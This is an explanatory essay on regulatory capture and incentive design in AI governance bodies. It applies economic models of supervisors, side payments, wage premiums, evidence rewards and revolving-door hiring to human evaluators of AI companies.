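# Incentives inside AI governance bodies and their effect on capture and compliance

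## Who takes part in an AI governance body and what capture means

An AI governance body is an institution that sets, checks or enforces requirements on companies that build artificial intelligence. Some are government offices that test new models. Others are private auditors, expert panels, or trusts and committees with power over a single company. A body's participants are the people who sit on it, work for it or fund it, and their careers, savings and budgets give them interests of their own. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades how such interests skew regulators' decisions, mostly in transport, energy, finance and medicines. Oversight of AI is much newer, so most of the firm evidence comes from those older fields.

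Suppose a company plans to release a new model in two weeks, and each month of delay would cost it $100 million. An evaluator (a person or organisation that tests or audits an AI company or its models) discovers that a patient user can get the model to help attack a power grid. The repair will take three months. Whether the fault goes into the report, and how prominently, therefore makes a $300 million difference to the company. The people who decide that will see hardly any of the money, but each has something smaller at stake.

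| Participant | What reporting may bring | What reporting may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tester on a salary | Professional credit, if others confirm the fault | Weeks of argument with the company's engineers; a poorer chance of a job there |
| Head of the evaluating organisation | A name for rigour | The next contract, or early access to the next model |
| Funder of the evaluator | Proof that the money bought something | A quarrel with a powerful company; a loss, if the funder holds its shares |
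| Trustee with a vote over the company's board | Less blame if an accident follows | Conflict with executives and fellow trustees |
| Official who receives the report | Credit for protecting the public | Blame for holding back a national industry |

The drawbacks in the right column appear within weeks. The benefits come later, and some never come, because nobody sees an attack that the report prevented. The table omits the people the attack would have hurt, though they have the most to gain from the report. Many testers would report the fault anyway, but a body that depends on every tester doing so is fragile.

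### Four kinds of body

The US government's testing institute is a small centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), inside the Commerce Department. Unlike a commission, it has no voting members. Its director reports up through the department, its staff work for the government, and it is publicly funded. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An office without its own statute depends on the officials above it for both its existence and its budget.

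METR, a California nonprofit that measures what the most advanced AI models can do, is one of the best-known private evaluators. Directors govern it, donors support it, and AI companies also hire people with its researchers' skills. Other private evaluators are businesses that charge the companies they test. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, sort auditors into the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and independent outsiders such as public bodies and academics. They compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, and found that government did more of the auditing where the possible harm to third parties was great and the information was sensitive. Public officials take part in every stage of certifying aircraft, for instance, while private auditors check radio devices. The study did not measure whose audits work better.

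Members of international expert panels mostly earn their living elsewhere. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity. UN officials do the staff work, and governments are among the funders. The panel writes assessments but cannot order companies to do anything. A distorted assessment would do harm through the rules that governments base on it.

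Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a body of the fourth kind, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members are trustees who elect a majority of the company's board. A trust or committee attached to a company usually gets its money, staff support and most of its information from that company. This makes it the best placed of the four kinds to intervene, but also the most exposed to influence from the people it watches.

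### Capture, political capture and compliance

A body is captured when its decisions are steadily bent away from its purpose and towards a particular interest. A single bad decision is not capture, and neither is incompetence. This definition is slightly wider than the one for regulators in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which covers regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Carpenter and Moss accept, though, that unions or activists could do the same.

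Identifying capture requires a definition of the body's purpose, and people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, so that capture means a departure from what the law set out to do. A private body has no statute, but a trust's charter or an auditor's published standard or contract can define the purpose instead.

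Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the good that regulation does but still leave the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the arrangement were scrapped or replaced. Suppose an institute costs $50 million a year and honest testing would prevent $500 million of harm. If pressure from companies cuts that to $200 million, the institute is weakly captured but still worth having. If its lenient certificates also persuade hospitals and utilities to trust models they would otherwise have avoided, the net benefit could fall below zero.

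Political capture is capture by politicians or officials, and it need not involve the companies being overseen. CAISSI shows how it can become possible. An Associated Press report of November 2026, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), says officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the same report, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. These reports establish a line of influence, but showing capture would take further evidence, such as test results that officials softened or buried for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Such results are very hard to find when the centre has stopped publishing its research.

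Compliance means that a company meets the requirements the body oversees. It does not show whether the body has been captured, because a company may comply fully with requirements that a captured body has made meaningless, or ignore a body that has not been captured but has no means of punishing it.

### Why companies tend to out-organise the public

The classic account of capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, and that the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He attributed this to how democracies make decisions. Citizens vote rarely and on everything at once, so they cannot vote on oil imports alone, and learning about a single policy takes time but hardly changes the outcome. An industry knows exactly what a policy is worth to it and can offer a political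 party the votes and resources it needs. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten determined opponents at the next election and have very few grateful supporters.

Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which by his figure cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year. Spread over roughly 200 million people, that is about $25 each, too little to organise over. The same reasoning applies more strongly to AI, because so few companies build the most advanced models. For example, a testing rule that cost five companies $100 million each and was worth $2 to each of 300 million residents would be worth having, since its benefits would total $600 million and its costs $500 million. But it would make sense for any one of the companies to spend millions fighting the rule, while no resident would have good reason to give up an afternoon to defend a $2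 benefit.

Capture can also produce strict rules. Stigler expected industries to want barriers against new rivals above all. The R Street Institute, a think tank that advocates private governance of AI in place of state regulation, applies this to AI companies, arguing that established developers may welcome strict safety rules whose costs fall hardest on smaller competitors. This is a good reason to examine who bears the burden of a rule, but a poor reason to assume that a strict rule must result from capture.

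Stigler overstated his case. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese point to environmental and consumer rules that passed despite industry opposition, and to the deregulation of American airlines and trucking only a few years after he wrote, which his theory had not led anyone to expect. The deeper problem is his evidence. Using data from 48 states in the early 1930s, he found that weight limits on trucks were stricter where railway hauls were shorter. Railways competed with trucks mainly on short hauls, so he took this as a sign of their influence. Carrigan and Coglianese answer that states with long hauls may simply have been thinly populated, and a heavy truck endangers fewer people on an empty road. If so, limits set to protect the public would have followed the same pattern as limits set to help the railways.

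Capture is hard to prove. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since it could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured, but as Carpenter and Moss observe, it proves only that one interested man predicted capture. A match between a body's decisions and what companies want is not enough proof either. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2013) lists other explanations for such a match, including the possibility that the industry and the public wanted the same thing. For example, an evaluator who passes a safe model does the job properly and also pleases the company.

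Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, to show that policy moved away from it towards the special interest, and to show that the interest acted deliberately and effectively enough to have caused a good part of the move. A more direct test of how incentives affect a particular body is whether its decisions shift with a participant's private stake while the facts stay the same. One could give identical test records to two groups of evaluators, pay one group in a way that depends on the company's goodwill, and compare the verdicts. Stigler's article contains a similar comparison. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. This is better evidence than his regression across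 48 states, because a given truck does the same damage to the road in both cases and only the railway's stake differs.

### The principal, the supervisor and the company

Stigler concluded that preaching to commissioners was useless, and that reformers should change the commission's political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the industry, but he did not say how. Carrigan and Coglianese note that he also treated legislators and agency staff as one group, although the two face different pressures. Later economists separated them in a model with three parties. A principal, such as a legislature, wants the company to behave safely but lacks the time and skill to watch it, so it appoints a supervisor to observe the company and report back. The third party is the company, which knows more about its own conduct than the other two.

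*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) illustrates the problem with a workshop. A worker makes parts, an engineer inspects a sample, and the owner sees only the delivery and the engineer's report. If the engineer draws a fixed salary and nobody else can reward him, he has no reason to lie, and the owner learns what he knows for the price of the salary. He has no special reason to inspect carefully either, but Tirole takes his effort as given. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, however, the two do best to under-report faults and share the proceeds, whatever sum the owner ties to the number of faults. In this simple case, the owner gets no information however much he pays, so he gains nothing by hiring an engineer. He can do better if he observes something else that tracks quality, because the engineer's pay can then depend on it. For AI models, accidents reported after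 release could serve this purpose, though they would come too late for the rarest and worst faults.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, cast Congress, a regulatory agency and a monopoly in these roles, and their main assumption about evidence fits AI testing well. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true circumstances and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it has and report that it found nothing. The evaluator in the power-grid case can do the same. Testers often fail to break a model in the time they have, so a report of no serious faults arouses no suspicion, and a reader cannot tell whether the evaluator found none or hid them.

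A side payment is anything of value that a company gives or promises a supervisor in return for leniency. Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are uncommon. They put more weight on the hope of a later job, and also list friendships, the industry's restraint in criticising the agency publicly, and help for elected politicians who have influence over the agency. Such favours are inefficient substitutes for money, so giving the agency a dollar's worth of benefit costs the firm more than a dollar. In the model, Congress does best to reduce what the firm could gain from a lenient report, even though this weakens the firm's incentive to cut its costs. Capture therefore does harm even when nobody accepts a favour, because Congress has already given up a better scheme to remove the temptation. The model also assumes that Congress wants what is best for society, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an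 oversimplification, and political capture begins when Congress has other aims.

The supervisor's power comes from hidden information, which is something the supervisor knows and the principal cannot check. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to handle this by choosing rules under which self-interested choices serve the intended purpose. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, modelled an institution as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns those messages into an outcome. A scheme is incentive-compatible when honest, careful work is also the participant's best choice. For the tester who found the power-grid fault, a flat salary is no longer incentive-compatible once the company can hint at a job. The designer may reward confirmed faults, penalise missed ones or bar the tester from taking the job. The right size of the rewards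 and penalties depends on the size of the side payment and the odds of exposure.

The theory shows that even the best rules have limits. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Nobel Prize's guide for general readers, gives an example in which Erika may sell Peter a piano. Each knows only what the piano is worth to themselves, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They should trade whenever Peter values it more, but Erika gains by asking for too much and Peter by offering too little. Under the best possible rule, they trade only when his value exceeds hers by at least 0.25, so they inevitably miss some good trades. Oversight probably has a similar limit, because getting the truth from people who would rather keep it to themselves involves some loss, which good rules can reduce but seldom eliminate.

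### Capture that better pay cannot cure

Some evaluators would clear the faulty model without expecting any favour in return. They studied alongside the company's engineers, see them at conferences, and have come to share their view that a fault so hard to trigger hardly matters. James Kwak calls this cultural capture in the title of his chapter for the volume that Carpenter and Moss edited. It may fall outside the editors' own definition, since the industry need not have intended anything, but it still biases decisions. The test of private stakes would also miss it, because these evaluators would return the same verdict however they were paid. A study that found no effect of pay would rule out one kind of capture but leave this one undetected. Recruiting people with different training and friends seems a more promising remedy than offering a bonus.

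Dependence on the company's information is even harder to remove. The R Street Institute argues that the complexity of AI models forces lawmakers and regulators to rely on industry expertise. Private evaluators face the same problem, so accepting this point does not require accepting the institute's case for private governance. Stein and colleagues note that any auditor must obtain information that the audited company controls, and then verify it. Even an honest, well-paid tester cannot report a fault in a version of the model that the company never handed over. A right of access helps if there are enough skilled staff to use it. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public bodies in jurisdictions as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for auditing alone, whereas ABC News describes the American centre as "tiny".

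## What it costs to keep a supervisor honest

In 1971 Stigler urged reformers to reward regulators for something other than their services to the industry. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), he and fellow economist Gary Becker asked how large such a reward must be. They treated a good wage as something a corrupt enforcer stands to lose. Their reasoning covers only supervisors who might be swayed by private gain.

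### The wage condition

Suppose a tester earns w at a governance body and could earn w₀ elsewhere. A company offers a side payment worth b if the tester leaves a fault out of the report, and there is a probability p that somebody finds out. In that event the tester loses both the job and the side payment and falls back on w₀. An honest tester earns w for certain. A dishonest one ends up with w + b with probability 1 − p, and with w₀ with probability p. Honesty pays at least as well when

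w ≥ (1 − p)(w + b) + p·w₀,

which rearranges to

w − w₀ ≥ (1 − p)b / p.

The left side is the pay premium, which is how much more the job pays than the tester's next best option. The right side is the side payment multiplied by the chance of getting away with taking it. For a side payment of $500,000, the minimum premiums are as follows.

| Chance of detection | Premium if the tester forfeits the side payment | Premium if the tester keeps it |
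|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $2,000,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.8 | $125,000 | $625,000 |

Raising the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the middle figure to a sixteenth. The last column, where the formula becomes b/p, covers favours that nobody can take back, such as salary the tester has already earned in a job at the company. With these favours, keeping the tester honest stays expensive even when detection is good.

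The premium can be spread over several years, because its effect depends on the total the tester would lose if dismissed. Ignoring interest, $50,000 a year for ten years is equivalent to $500,000 in one year. A tester whose contract ends next month therefore has almost nothing to lose, however high the salary. Doubts about whether an office will survive have the same effect on everyone in it.

Officials do seem to look ahead in this way. In *Corruption Dynamics*, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012) studied theft from an Indian scheme that guarantees people paid work, when the scheme's statutory wage rose. They measured theft by comparing official records with their own household survey. The higher wage gave officials more to steal now, but also more to steal in future, and so a stronger reason not to risk their posts. They estimate that this second effect reduced the wage increase's total impact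 on theft by about 64%. The result supports the theory, but uncomfortably, because the prospect of further theft restrained these officials. An evaluator who expects years of small favours from a company might likewise refuse to join in one glaring cover-up.

### Bonds and deferred pay

Paying every tester a $500,000 premium is an expensive way to prevent misconduct that most of them would never commit. The body can lower the cost by requiring a bond, a deposit that it returns at the end of an honest career and keeps if it discovers misconduct. A bond of size B deters misconduct as much as a premium of the same size, so the condition becomes w − w₀ + B ≥ (1 − p)b/p. With a 50% chance of detection and a $500,000 side payment, a $400,000 bond reduces the required premium to $100,000.

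Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, credit Becker and Stigler with considering both bonds and rewards. Study notes on Becker and Stigler's article, published as *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), mention a similar scheme, in which the government recovers the cost of high wages by charging an entrance fee. People will pay the fee because the job pays more than they could earn elsewhere. If the fee equals the total wage premium, the tester earns no more over a whole career than in another job, but always stands to lose the higher wage if dismissed.

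Few researchers in their twenties have $400,000 to deposit. A deferred pension solves this by collecting the bond in instalments. A tester who accepts $40,000 a year less than the job would otherwise pay, for ten years, builds up a $400,000 pension (again ignoring interest) and forfeits it if misconduct comes to light. The deterrent is weak at first, because after one year the tester has only $40,000 to lose. The body must also be able to withdraw the pension after the tester has left, since a fault the tester hid may be discovered only when somebody exploits it. Whoever holds the bond or pension gains by alleging misconduct, so an independent party should decide when the tester forfeits it.

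Deferred pay suits professions where people stay in one job for a long time. A young researcher who expects to change jobs every two or three years will put little value on a pension that takes ten years to build up, and may apply elsewhere.

### What happened in Buenos Aires

The best test of the wage condition comes from purchasing at Buenos Aires's 33 public hospitals, each of which had its own purchasing office. In September 1996 the city's health secretariat began requiring the hospitals to report what they paid for certain basic goods, and in October it began sending out comparisons that identified those paying the most and the least. Because the goods were the same everywhere, a high price suggested either a kickback or a careless buyer.

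Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, found that prices fell by 15% over the first nine months, then gradually rose but stayed 10% below their starting level. An earlier study of the same purchases, Schargrodsky, Mera and Weinschelbaum (2000), in *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina*, shows that the fall began as soon as the secretariat asked for figures, before any comparisons had gone out. At that point buyers knew that somebody was going to look at the figures, but they could not yet have learned from the comparisons where supplies were cheaper.

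*Pay for honesty* (2008), a brief from the anti-corruption resource centre U4, reports that hospital purchasing managers earned $1,295 a month on average, about $375 more than people of their age and experience would have earned elsewhere. The premium varied between hospitals, so Schargrodsky and colleagues could check whether managers with more to lose paid lower prices for supplies. They found no statistically significant effect over the whole period. They considered whether there was no corruption to deter, or whether managers had no real influence over purchases, among other explanations, but neither of these fitted what people in the hospitals told them. Their remaining explanation was that managers saw no danger of losing their jobs. U4 adds that the city did not dismiss, discipline or investigate any purchasing managers while it was collecting the evidence.

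Di Tella and Schargrodsky then separated the phases of the crackdown. In the first phase, when managers could expect the closest auditing, higher pay made no difference to the prices they paid for supplies. In the last phase, when auditing was moderate, a 10% higher wage was associated with prices more than 2% lower.

The wage condition predicts this pattern. Extra pay adds nothing when detection is nearly certain, because hardly any premium is needed, and no realistic premium is enough when detection is very unlikely. A premium of $375 a month comes to $45,000 over ten years. That outweighs side payments of up to $45,000 if the chance of detection is 50%, up to $11,250 if it is 20%, and up to about $450 if it is 1%.

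Prices measure corruption only indirectly, and a manager who feared an audit may simply have bargained harder. The fear also faded. U4's *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption* notes that average prices rose during the last five months, seemingly because purchasing officers had grown used to reporting and had noticed that nobody was punished. Audits that never lead to a penalty will presumably lose their effect eventually, and good pay will lose its effect with them.

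In Venezuela, hospitals that paid their purchasing managers more also paid more for medical supplies, the opposite of what would be expected if higher pay discouraged corruption. Staff estimated a 31% chance of being caught for graft and a 72% chance for an unexcused absence, and 40% of hospitals reported never having investigated possible graft. The researchers suspected that some hospital directors and purchasing managers were colluding, and that generous salaries were another way of taking money out of the hospital. Schargrodsky and colleagues cite Van Rijckeghem and Weder, who found less corruption where civil servants earned more, but that study compared whole countries and relied on surveys of perceived corruption.

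Higher pay probably does less to prevent misconduct in AI testing than in hospital purchasing, because the misconduct is harder to detect. Anyone can compare two prices for the same bandage, but finding out that an evaluator has suppressed a fault requires testing the model again or obtaining the evaluator's records. A public AI institute that raised salaries without paying for such checks would resemble the hospitals before the secretariat asked for prices.

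### When the company pays more than the supervisor's employer

The Buenos Aires managers had a premium to lose, but many testers at public institutes would earn more by leaving, because AI companies pay skilled researchers far more than governments do. If a tester makes $180,000 at the institute and could make $600,000 at a company, the premium is minus $420,000 a year. The condition then fails even if detection is certain, because a dismissed tester could take the higher-paying job.

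Matching the company's pay would mean raising the salaries of 300 testers by $420,000 each, at a cost of $126 million a year. That is more than most governments would readily spend on salaries for one small office, though not much more than a month's delay costs the company with the power-grid fault.

A cheaper approach is to reduce what the tester could earn after being caught. The $600,000 offer is open to a tester with a clean record. If exposure barred the tester from the whole industry and left only a $120,000 job, the $180,000 salary would carry a premium of $60,000 a year, or $600,000 over ten years. That outweighs a $500,000 side payment at even odds. A public register of evaluators who have concealed results could therefore work as well as a large raise if companies respected it, though the company that benefited from the concealment might be the least inclined to do so.

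This arithmetic does not explain why most honest testers at public institutes are honest. They knowingly took the lower salary, often because they care about the work. The rewards in the next remedy make it more important to know whether large sums of money would weaken that motive.

### Rewards for handing over the evidence

Good pay deters concealment only if somebody is likely to discover it. When a tester can hide a fault without leaving a trace, the chance of discovery, p, is close to zero and the premium would have to be enormous. The alternative is to pay the supervisor for producing the evidence.

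Tirole's workshop owner gained nothing by tying the engineer's pay to the number of faults, because the engineer and worker could pass money between them without loss. Laffont and Tirole assume that some value is lost in the transfer. Suppose that hiding the evidence is worth G to the company, and that the supervisor receives a fraction k of the value of what the company spends on favours. The company will spend at most G, so the supervisor can receive at most kG. If the supervisor earns a reward R for handing over the evidence, and R is at least kG, the company cannot offer enough to make hiding it worthwhile, and the scheme is collusion-proof.

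In their notation, giving the agency one dollar of benefit costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, so k equals 1/(1 + λ). They prove that Congress loses nothing by using only collusion-proof schemes, so the best arrangement in their model involves no favours. The agency earns the reward only if it proves that the firm's costs are low, which the firm wants to hide. If it reports nothing or proves that costs are high, it gets its ordinary income.

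To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the delay over the power-grid fault would cost $300 million, which is G. Suppose also that k is 1%, because the company does not dare pay cash and the evaluator gets only modest enjoyment from consultancies, invitations and the goodwill of executives. The reward must then be at least $3 million. If k were 0.1%, $300,000 would be enough. If the company could hand over half of what it spent, the reward would have to be $150 million, which no government would pay. So any rule that makes favours harder to pass on saves money on rewards.

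The body pays the $3 million reward only when someone produces proof. If one model in ten has such a fault and the evaluator finds it, the average bill is $300,000 a model. Society loses less than the body pays, because the reward itself only moves money from taxpayers to the evaluator. The loss comes from the economic damage done by raising the tax, which Laffont and Tirole put at around 30 cents per dollar in the United States, or $900,000 for each reward paid.

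In the model, the agency is a single person. A real institute has testers, managers and a director, and several of them may be able to suppress a finding. If the $3 million goes to the tester but the director edits the report, the company will make its offer to the director. Each person who could suppress the evidence on their own must therefore stand to gain enough from its release, and the total can reach several times kG.

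A company can also pay the supervisor to stop looking before there is any evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to this case. Suppose that thorough testing costs the evaluator $100,000 in effort and has a one-in-ten chance of finding the fault. A $3 million reward is then worth $300,000 on average, or $200,000 after the effort. The company gains $30 million on average if the evaluator does not look, and 1% of that is $300,000, so it can outbid the reward. To prevent this, the reward has to rise by the cost of testing divided by the chance of success, which is $1 million here and brings the reward to $4 million. With even odds of finding the fault, the increase would be only $200,000. Bac and Kucuksenel likewise conclude that the principal can ignore advance payments when looking costs little and is likely to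 succeed.

The company may not be the only party that wants information hidden. Laffont and Tirole add environmentalists who suffer from the firm's pollution and want it to produce less. Without proof that the firm's costs are high, Congress holds output down; with proof, it would set the right level for a high-cost firm. The environmentalists would therefore pay to suppress that proof, so Congress must offer the supervisor a second reward for revealing it. The two pressures add up because both groups prefer Congress to be uninformed. Assuming Congress cannot shut the firm down, better-organised environmentalists even leave the firm with a larger profit. In AI, a rival that profits from a competitor's delay could similarly pay to suppress proof that the competitor's model is safe. An evaluator rewarded only for bad news would then have no reward to offset the rival's offer.

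### Shrinking what the company has at stake

Since the reward is kG, a principal can also save money by reducing G, which Laffont and Tirole regard as the main response to capture. G is the difference between the company's outcome after a damaging report and its outcome after a report with no findings, so the principal can reduce G by changing either outcome.

In the model, Congress makes hiding low costs less profitable by weakening the rewards for cutting costs. An AI regulator could do something similar by limiting an AI model that has passed its tests to a small group of users for the first few months. If that restriction costs the company $200 million and a proven fault still costs it $300 million, the gain from hiding the fault drops to $100 million and the supervisor's reward falls from $3 million to $1 million. The drawback is that every company with a clean report loses the $200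 million, even if its model has no faults.

It is often less wasteful to soften the consequences of a damaging report. Suppose the company could still release the model on time by switching off everything related to electricity networks until the repair is done, and that this would cost $20 million. The reward would then need to be only $200,000. This works only if the restriction contains the danger. Otherwise, the regulator gets honest reports by doing too little about the problems they reveal.

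Testing earlier may be the cheapest remedy. The fault costs $300 million because it came to light two weeks before the release. If the evaluator had tested the model three months earlier, the company could have fixed the fault without delaying the release, and would have had little reason to hide it. But an early version differs from the finished one, so some testing must still happen near the end, when the stakes are high.

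Laffont and Tirole extended the idea in a companion paper of 1989, where they ask why some legislatures forbid regulators to pay money to the firms they oversee. The ban only does harm when the regulator is honest. If the regulator sides with the firm, the better arrangement depends partly on how much the two could gain by colluding under each. It also depends on how strongly each encourages consumers or journalists to investigate. If these outsiders find hard evidence of wrongdoing, a court overrules the decision and the regulator loses its income. A rule that fixed the length of delay for each class of proven fault would similarly narrow an AI regulator's discretion. Officials would have less to offer a firm in return for favours, but they could no longer adjust the delay to an unusual case.

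### Dividing supervision between agencies

It is harder for a company to win over two supervisors than one. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, find that splitting tasks and sources of information among self-interested regulators can reduce each one's freedom to collude, which makes a collusion-proof scheme easier to achieve.

A simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose two agencies separately test the model with the power-grid fault, each with an even chance of finding it. If one finds it and considers keeping quiet, the other still has a 50% chance of finding and reporting it. The first agency's silence is therefore worth $150 million to the company, not $300 million, and a reward of $1.5 million is enough. If both find the fault, the company has to pay both to keep quiet. At k = 1%, matching each reward would cost $150 million,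 so matching both would use up the company's entire $300 million gain.

If one agency has a 50% chance of finding the fault in a faulty model and receives $3 million when it does, rewards average $1.5 million per faulty model. Two agencies with the same chance and a $1.5 million reward each cost the same in total, but the chance that at least one finds the fault rises to 75%. A second agency also makes concealment more likely to be detected, so the wage premium can be lower. If the chance of detecting concealment rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the premium that outweighs a $500,000 side payment falls from $2 million to about $333,000.

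These savings disappear if the company knows what each agency has found. Once it learns that the second agency missed the fault, the first agency's silence is worth the full $300 million again, and a $1.5 million reward is too small. So each agency should submit its report before the company or the other agency sees it. This conflicts with the usual practice of discussing findings with the developer along the way, which helps clear up mistakes.

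Having a second agency means doing the work twice. It needs its own testers, computing and access to the model, and the company must answer two sets of questions and trust two organisations with its secrets. Skilled testers are scarce, so each agency may end up with half the talent. Assigning cyberattacks to one and biological weapons to the other, for example, would avoid the duplication, but each would again be the only agency that knows about faults in its area. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) identifies a less obvious drawback. In its model, having two regulators instead of one reduces the profit a firm makes from its private information, but also moves the firm's output further from the efficient level. For AI, the equivalent would be useful, safe models that arrive late or in a restricted form because two cautious agencies each added a condition.

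### If a supervisor can invent a fault

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. If it could, rewarding it for evidence would also encourage it to lie. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish three abuses by law enforcers: taking money to ignore a real offence (bribery), reporting an innocent person (framing), and demanding money not to frame someone (extortion). Higher rewards for reporting offences discourage bribery, because the enforcer gives up more by staying silent, but they also make framing profitable and the threat of it believable.

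In Polinsky and Shavell's main numerical example, the fine for an offence is $10,000. Each party to a bribe has a 10% chance of being caught and fined another $10,000, so stopping bribery would take a reward to the enforcer of $8,000. But an enforcer who frames somebody has only a 6% chance of being caught and fined $10,000. The expected fine is $600, and any reward above $638 makes framing worthwhile. The best policy is the $638 reward, which prevents framing but leaves offenders paying bribes of $7,546. When Polinsky and Shavell make framing harder and give enforcers less bargaining power over bribes, the best reward rises to $9,600. This stops bribery, but innocent people targeted by an enforcer pay $9,386 each to be left alone.

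False accusations hurt their victims and also weaken deterrence. If an offender expects to lose $1,000 and an innocent person expects to lose $200, breaking the law costs only $800 more than obeying it. Similarly, an AI company that expected trouble from its evaluator no matter how carefully it worked would have less reason to take care.

This makes the $3 million reward look riskier. Two weeks before the release, an evaluator could threaten to describe a harmless oddity as a serious fault, and the company might pay a great deal to avoid the argument. By Polinsky and Shavell's formula, a $3 million reward is safe only if the chance of discovering a fabrication is at least 75%, assuming a dishonest evaluator who is caught returns the reward and pays a $1 million penalty.

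A second team can check some faults before anyone receives a reward. For example, a tester who reports a fault involving the power grid can hand over the exact inputs, and the second team can try them on the same version of the model. Judgements of severity are much easier to slant, because honest experts may disagree about whether an attack plan would work in practice, and rerunning the test won't settle the disagreement. Large rewards should therefore go to testers who find faults that others can reproduce.

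Polinsky and Shavell also reach the odd conclusion that the law should not punish extortion. In their model, an enforcer who is deterred from extortion will frame the victim instead, which is worse. They accept that the result may not hold if framing someone takes effort or if many threats are bluffs. Both seem likely in AI testing, where a convincing false report would take weeks of work.

Penalties for corruption can also backfire. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, model an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and may take bribes. They find that raising the penalty can increase pollution. One possible reason is that the inspector searches for violations partly in the hope of a bribe, and searches less once bribes become too risky. They do not conclude that society should tolerate bribery, which they call an inefficient way to motivate an inspector. But a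 body that cracks down on side payments may need to give its evaluators another reason to search hard.

### Money and the sense of public service

Large rewards may also change how testers see the job. Laffont and Tirole count officials' concern for public service among the reasons why favours are worth less to them than they cost the firm, so a conscientious tester has a low k. If a $3 million reward taught testers to think of evidence as something with a price, k might rise from 1% to 2%, and the reward would have to double to $6 million to have the same effect.

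The two hospital studies give mixed hints about whether higher pay displaces a sense of duty, and neither measured anyone's motives. In Venezuela, doctors often left the hospital during paid hours to see private patients. They did so less where staff thought detection was more likely, but more where salaries were higher. The salary pattern is what one would expect if money displaced duty, although hospitals with an absence problem may also have raised pay to try to solve it. The Buenos Aires result points the other way, since better-paid managers bought at lower prices once there was moderate auditing.

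Both also concern salaries, which don't show an employee what a particular finding is worth. Paying for each piece of evidence seems more likely to make employees treat a duty as a trade, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that it also leads them to put less effort into unrewarded work, such as helping with a colleague's investigation. They suggest that drawbacks like these help explain why governments make little use of such payments and mostly use better chances of promotion to reward enforcers who catch violators.

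## The promise of a later job in the industry

For most testers at a public institute, a post at an AI company would be worth far more than a promotion. Critics call the movement of staff between an oversight body and the companies it oversees the revolving door. Laffont and Tirole thought the hope of a later job was a more likely favour than a cash bribe, but their model assumes that the company keeps its promise. A tester who hides a fault after a hint about a job has no contract and cannot complain if the offer never comes. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) work out when the tester would believe the hint anyway.

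### Why a job is easier to promise than a bribe

In the model, a company develops one product after another. Each product earns the company G if the regulator allows it. With probability q, the product is unsafe and does damage D to other people. D is larger than G, so the regulator should block a product it knows to be unsafe. But G is larger than qD, the average damage, so the regulator should allow a product when it has no evidence either way. A report with no findings therefore gets the product approved, which gives the company a reason to offer something in return for such a report.

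A new expert examines each product and finds proof of danger if it is unsafe, and nothing if it is safe. The expert cannot invent proof but can hide it, unless it is of a kind that nobody could hide, which happens with probability η (eta). Hiding proof leaves the expert worse off by c, for example through trouble or a bad conscience. After the examination, the expert leaves the agency, and the company may offer a job. Other employers in the industry would pay the expert an ordinary salary, so the reward for silence is whatever the company pays above that.

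Under the unspoken deal, the company pays this premium to every expert who reports nothing. Experts hide what they can as long as the company has always paid, but if it fails to pay even once, no later expert hides anything. A new tester can learn of the deal just by noticing that the people who caused no trouble now have good jobs.

A secret bribe cannot support the same deal. The next expert sees the last one's report but not whether the company paid, so the company loses nothing by keeping the money, and an expert who foresees this will not hide the proof. Paying in advance fails too, because an expert who already has the money gains nothing more by staying silent. Experts could tell their successors whether the company paid, but in the model this works only if sending such messages has no downside for the sender, and admitting to a crime usually does. Hiring a former official is public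 and legal, and the company can always say that it wanted the expertise. Whistleblower protection does little here, since there may be no agreement to expose.

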